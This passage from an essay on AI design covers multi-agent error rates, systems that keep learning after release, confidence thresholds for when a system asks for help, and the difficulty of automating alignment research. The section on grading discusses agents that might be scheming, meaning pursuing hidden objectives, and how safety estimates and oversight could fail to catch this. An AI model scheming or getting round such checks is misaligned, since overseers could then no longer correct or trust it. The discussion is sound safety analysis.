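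Kim and colleagues estimate that, in teams of agents, errors multiplied 17-fold when the agents worked independently and about fourfold when a central agent checked their work. Adding agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent could already do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks.

These results count against Drexler's claim that services would lose no efficiency or generality. They support his emphasis on independent checks, but they don't settle whether bounded parts are easier to control, as he argues. A single general model is a sensible starting point for most work. Adapters suit a developer who keeps adding known tasks, and teams suit long jobs that can be split into independent parts.

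### Learning after release

In all of these designs, people decide when the system should learn something new. Dupoux and colleagues want the system to decide this itself. Their architecture has three parts. System A learns by observing and builds a model that predicts what will happen. System B learns by acting and finding out what works. System M controls the other two, using simple signals such as how uncertain they are or how wrong their last predictions were.

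Suppose a home robot's predictions start to fail when it encounters an unfamiliar coffee machine. System M might direct the robot's cameras towards a person using the machine, store what they record, and have System A learn from it. System M could then have System B practise, first in simulation using System A's predictions and later on the real machine.

System M's rules would stay fixed during the robot's life. A slower process modelled on evolution would find them by running many simulated lives, scoring each one as a whole, and adjusting the starting design φ to improve the score. People would design only the scoring rule and the simulated environments by hand.

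Building the environments would take a lot of work, since good environments are already one of the main costs of training agents. The computation would also be enormous, because a whole life provides a single data point for the outer process. Dupoux and colleagues expect that process to need millions of lives with millions of learning examples in each, or at least 10¹² examples in total.

Nobody has built the complete architecture, which Dupoux and colleagues call a blueprint, but some parts have worked on their own. MuZero, a DeepMind program, learned to predict how games such as Go unfold and used its predictions to plan moves. Other systems choose which examples to learn from or adjust themselves slightly while in use, though Dupoux and colleagues regard these adjustments as minor variations on a rigid system.

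Thórisson has long pursued a similar goal by a different route. In *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence*, Thórisson (2017) argued that a highly autonomous system should need very little built-in knowledge beyond a small "seed" from which to start learning. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes an architecture of this kind called AERA. People write the seed, which includes the system's goals and limits. As it runs, AERA builds many small models of how its surroundings behave, drops those that perform poorly, and uses the rest to predict and plan. It also models its own behaviour so that it can rewrite parts of its program.

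AERA can't rewrite the part of itself that manages its motivations, because it might then remove the constraints its designers set. It can rely on ready-made components for jobs such as recognising speech.

Nivel and colleagues built a prototype that learned by observation to take part in real-time dialogue with people. This is more than Dupoux and colleagues have shown, but a single task provides little evidence about whether the same seed would develop many different skills. Thórisson (2020), in *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, adds that a learner's first knowledge of a new situation will probably be partly wrong, so it has to be able to correct particular pieces of what it knows.

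Learning after release makes a system harder to approve, because the system a regulator tests in January will have changed by June. Nivel and colleagues accept that their machine may respond differently the second time it meets the same situation, and restrict it to jobs where that is tolerable. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge a tension between adaptability and control, and suggest that people may need ways to audit System M and intervene in it. A more cautious developer could let a system learn only in a new adapter, test that adapter, and remove it if anything went wrong.

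### Acting alone or asking for help

A system that is unreliable on some tasks can still work mostly alone if it can identify which tasks it is likely to get wrong. In selective action, the system estimates the chance that its answer is right, acts if the estimate is above a threshold, and otherwise asks a person. Its coverage is the share of tasks on which it acts alone.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 familiar insurance claims, and its confidence is accurate:

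| Confidence | Claims | Errors if it acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 |
| 95% | 200 | 10 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 |

Raising the threshold reduces both coverage and errors. Suppose each question to a person costs $1 and always gets a correct answer, while each error costs $10.

| The system acts alone when its confidence is at least | Coverage | Errors | Error rate when acting alone | Total cost |
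|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 95 | 9.5% | $950 |
| 80% | 90% | 55 | 6.1% | $650 |
| 95% | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | $450 |
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | $550 |

The system should act when the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of asking. With confidence p, that means

p > 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error).

Here the threshold is 90 per cent, so the system should handle the top two groups without asking. If an error cost $1,000, the threshold would be 99.9 per cent and the system should ask about every claim.

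This works only if the confidence is accurate, which is much harder to ensure on new tasks. Suppose the insurer moves the system from car claims to flood claims. It still reports at least 95 per cent confidence on 700 of 1,000 claims, but is right on only 80 per cent of those, so it makes 140 errors instead of 15. Its coverage hasn't changed, so a manager who tracks only how often it needs help would not notice the extra errors.

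Latent-LoRA's router can produce such false confidence because its probabilities must add up to one over the known tasks, with no option for "none of these". An input from a new task might have a likelihood of 10⁻⁴⁰ under one known task and 10⁻⁴³ under another. It fits neither, but the router would give the first a probability of 99.9 per cent.

A designer could have the system ask for help when an input's likelihood falls below a set minimum for every known task. This would catch inputs that look unfamiliar but miss those that look familiar and need a different answer. For example, a claim form may keep the same layout after the law changes.

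The surest remedy is to check a random sample of the system's work on the new task. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of answering 300 cases without a mistake. So 300 correct answers in a row are good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, while 30 in a row show only that it is probably below 10 per cent. This is a strong reason to save some examples of the new task for testing instead of using them all for training. The tests have to cover the cases that the system would handle alone, and people have to be able to tell whether its answers are right.

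### When people can't grade the work

Sometimes even experts can't reliably tell whether an answer is right. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider a plan to have AI agents research alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each generation of agents would help estimate the risk that the next one is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to mislead anyone.

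Safety is hard to measure because researchers can't safely give an advanced system the chance to cause a disaster and see what happens. They rely on indirect tests, such as tests of honesty, and have to judge what the results imply. It is also hard to combine the evidence. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, all ten would be misleading about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and would all be misleading if it were, the chance is at least 5 per cent.

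Training on human approval doesn't solve this, because people approve errors they don't notice. One of a designer's two main options is to train agents on related work that people can grade, and rely on the skill transferring. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. If people can't grade the new designs, they also can't directly measure whether the skill transferred.

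The other option is scalable oversight, which tries to make difficult tasks easier to judge, for instance by having two AI systems debate them or by breaking them into smaller questions. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgement. They also think existing methods don't combine answers well when those answers share sources of error.

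They consider several replies:

- People make mistakes in research too. Bowkis and colleagues agree, but expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training would remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the others, agents may make mistakes that no person would, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake.
- Training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks might transfer to work that nobody can check, as models' success at writing seems to suggest. Their answer is that people can judge writing fairly well, so its quality is better explained by training on human feedback or similar tasks.
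- Science usually corrects its errors through repeated testing. They reply that an overconfident safety estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

The answer about writing seems right. Most evidence of transfer comes from tasks researchers could grade, since they couldn't have measured it otherwise, and transfer to unfamiliar environments has often been much weaker than transfer to harder versions of the same task. The answer about repeated testing is more debatable. A flawed system might first show its faults in small, recoverable ways, and Bowkis and colleagues say misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but they doubt this will continue once systems exceed human ability.

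Their argument shows that a designer could not easily confirm that transfer had worked, but it doesn't prove that transfer will fail. They suggest testing methods on work that experts can grade but ordinary judges cannot, or on finished research whose results the model hasn't seen. These tests could show whether a method helps people judge work beyond their own expertise, though they can't fully settle whether it would still help with work that no expert can judge.

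### Keeping generality and autonomy apart

Some people concerned with AI safety would prefer not to combine autonomy and generality, at least until alignment methods improve. They would allow general systems that only answer questions and leave every action to a person, and autonomous systems that do one narrow job, such as driving within an approved operating domain. A person can review a general system's plan before acting on it, and engineers can test a narrow system's job thoroughly. A system that is both general and autonomous has neither safeguard. This concern applies even if the two properties are easy to combine, and is more urgent in that case.

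The usual reply is that a general tool is easy to turn into an agent. A short program can prompt a model for the next step, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat. Companies have a reason to do this, since having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. Drexler meant his proposed services to make general agents unnecessary, but he conceded that the services would make such agents easier to build. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expected people to build the agents unless someone actively prevented it.

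The reply is right that conversion is easy, but a converted model may not be a good agent. Liu and colleagues' model, for instance, failed most household tasks until they trained it in the household environment. That training was modest compared with what it takes to build a language model, so it would slow a determined developer only a little. Keeping autonomy and generality separate therefore depends mostly on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse to connect it to tools and can watch for customers who build their own loop around it, but it can do neither once anyone can download the model.
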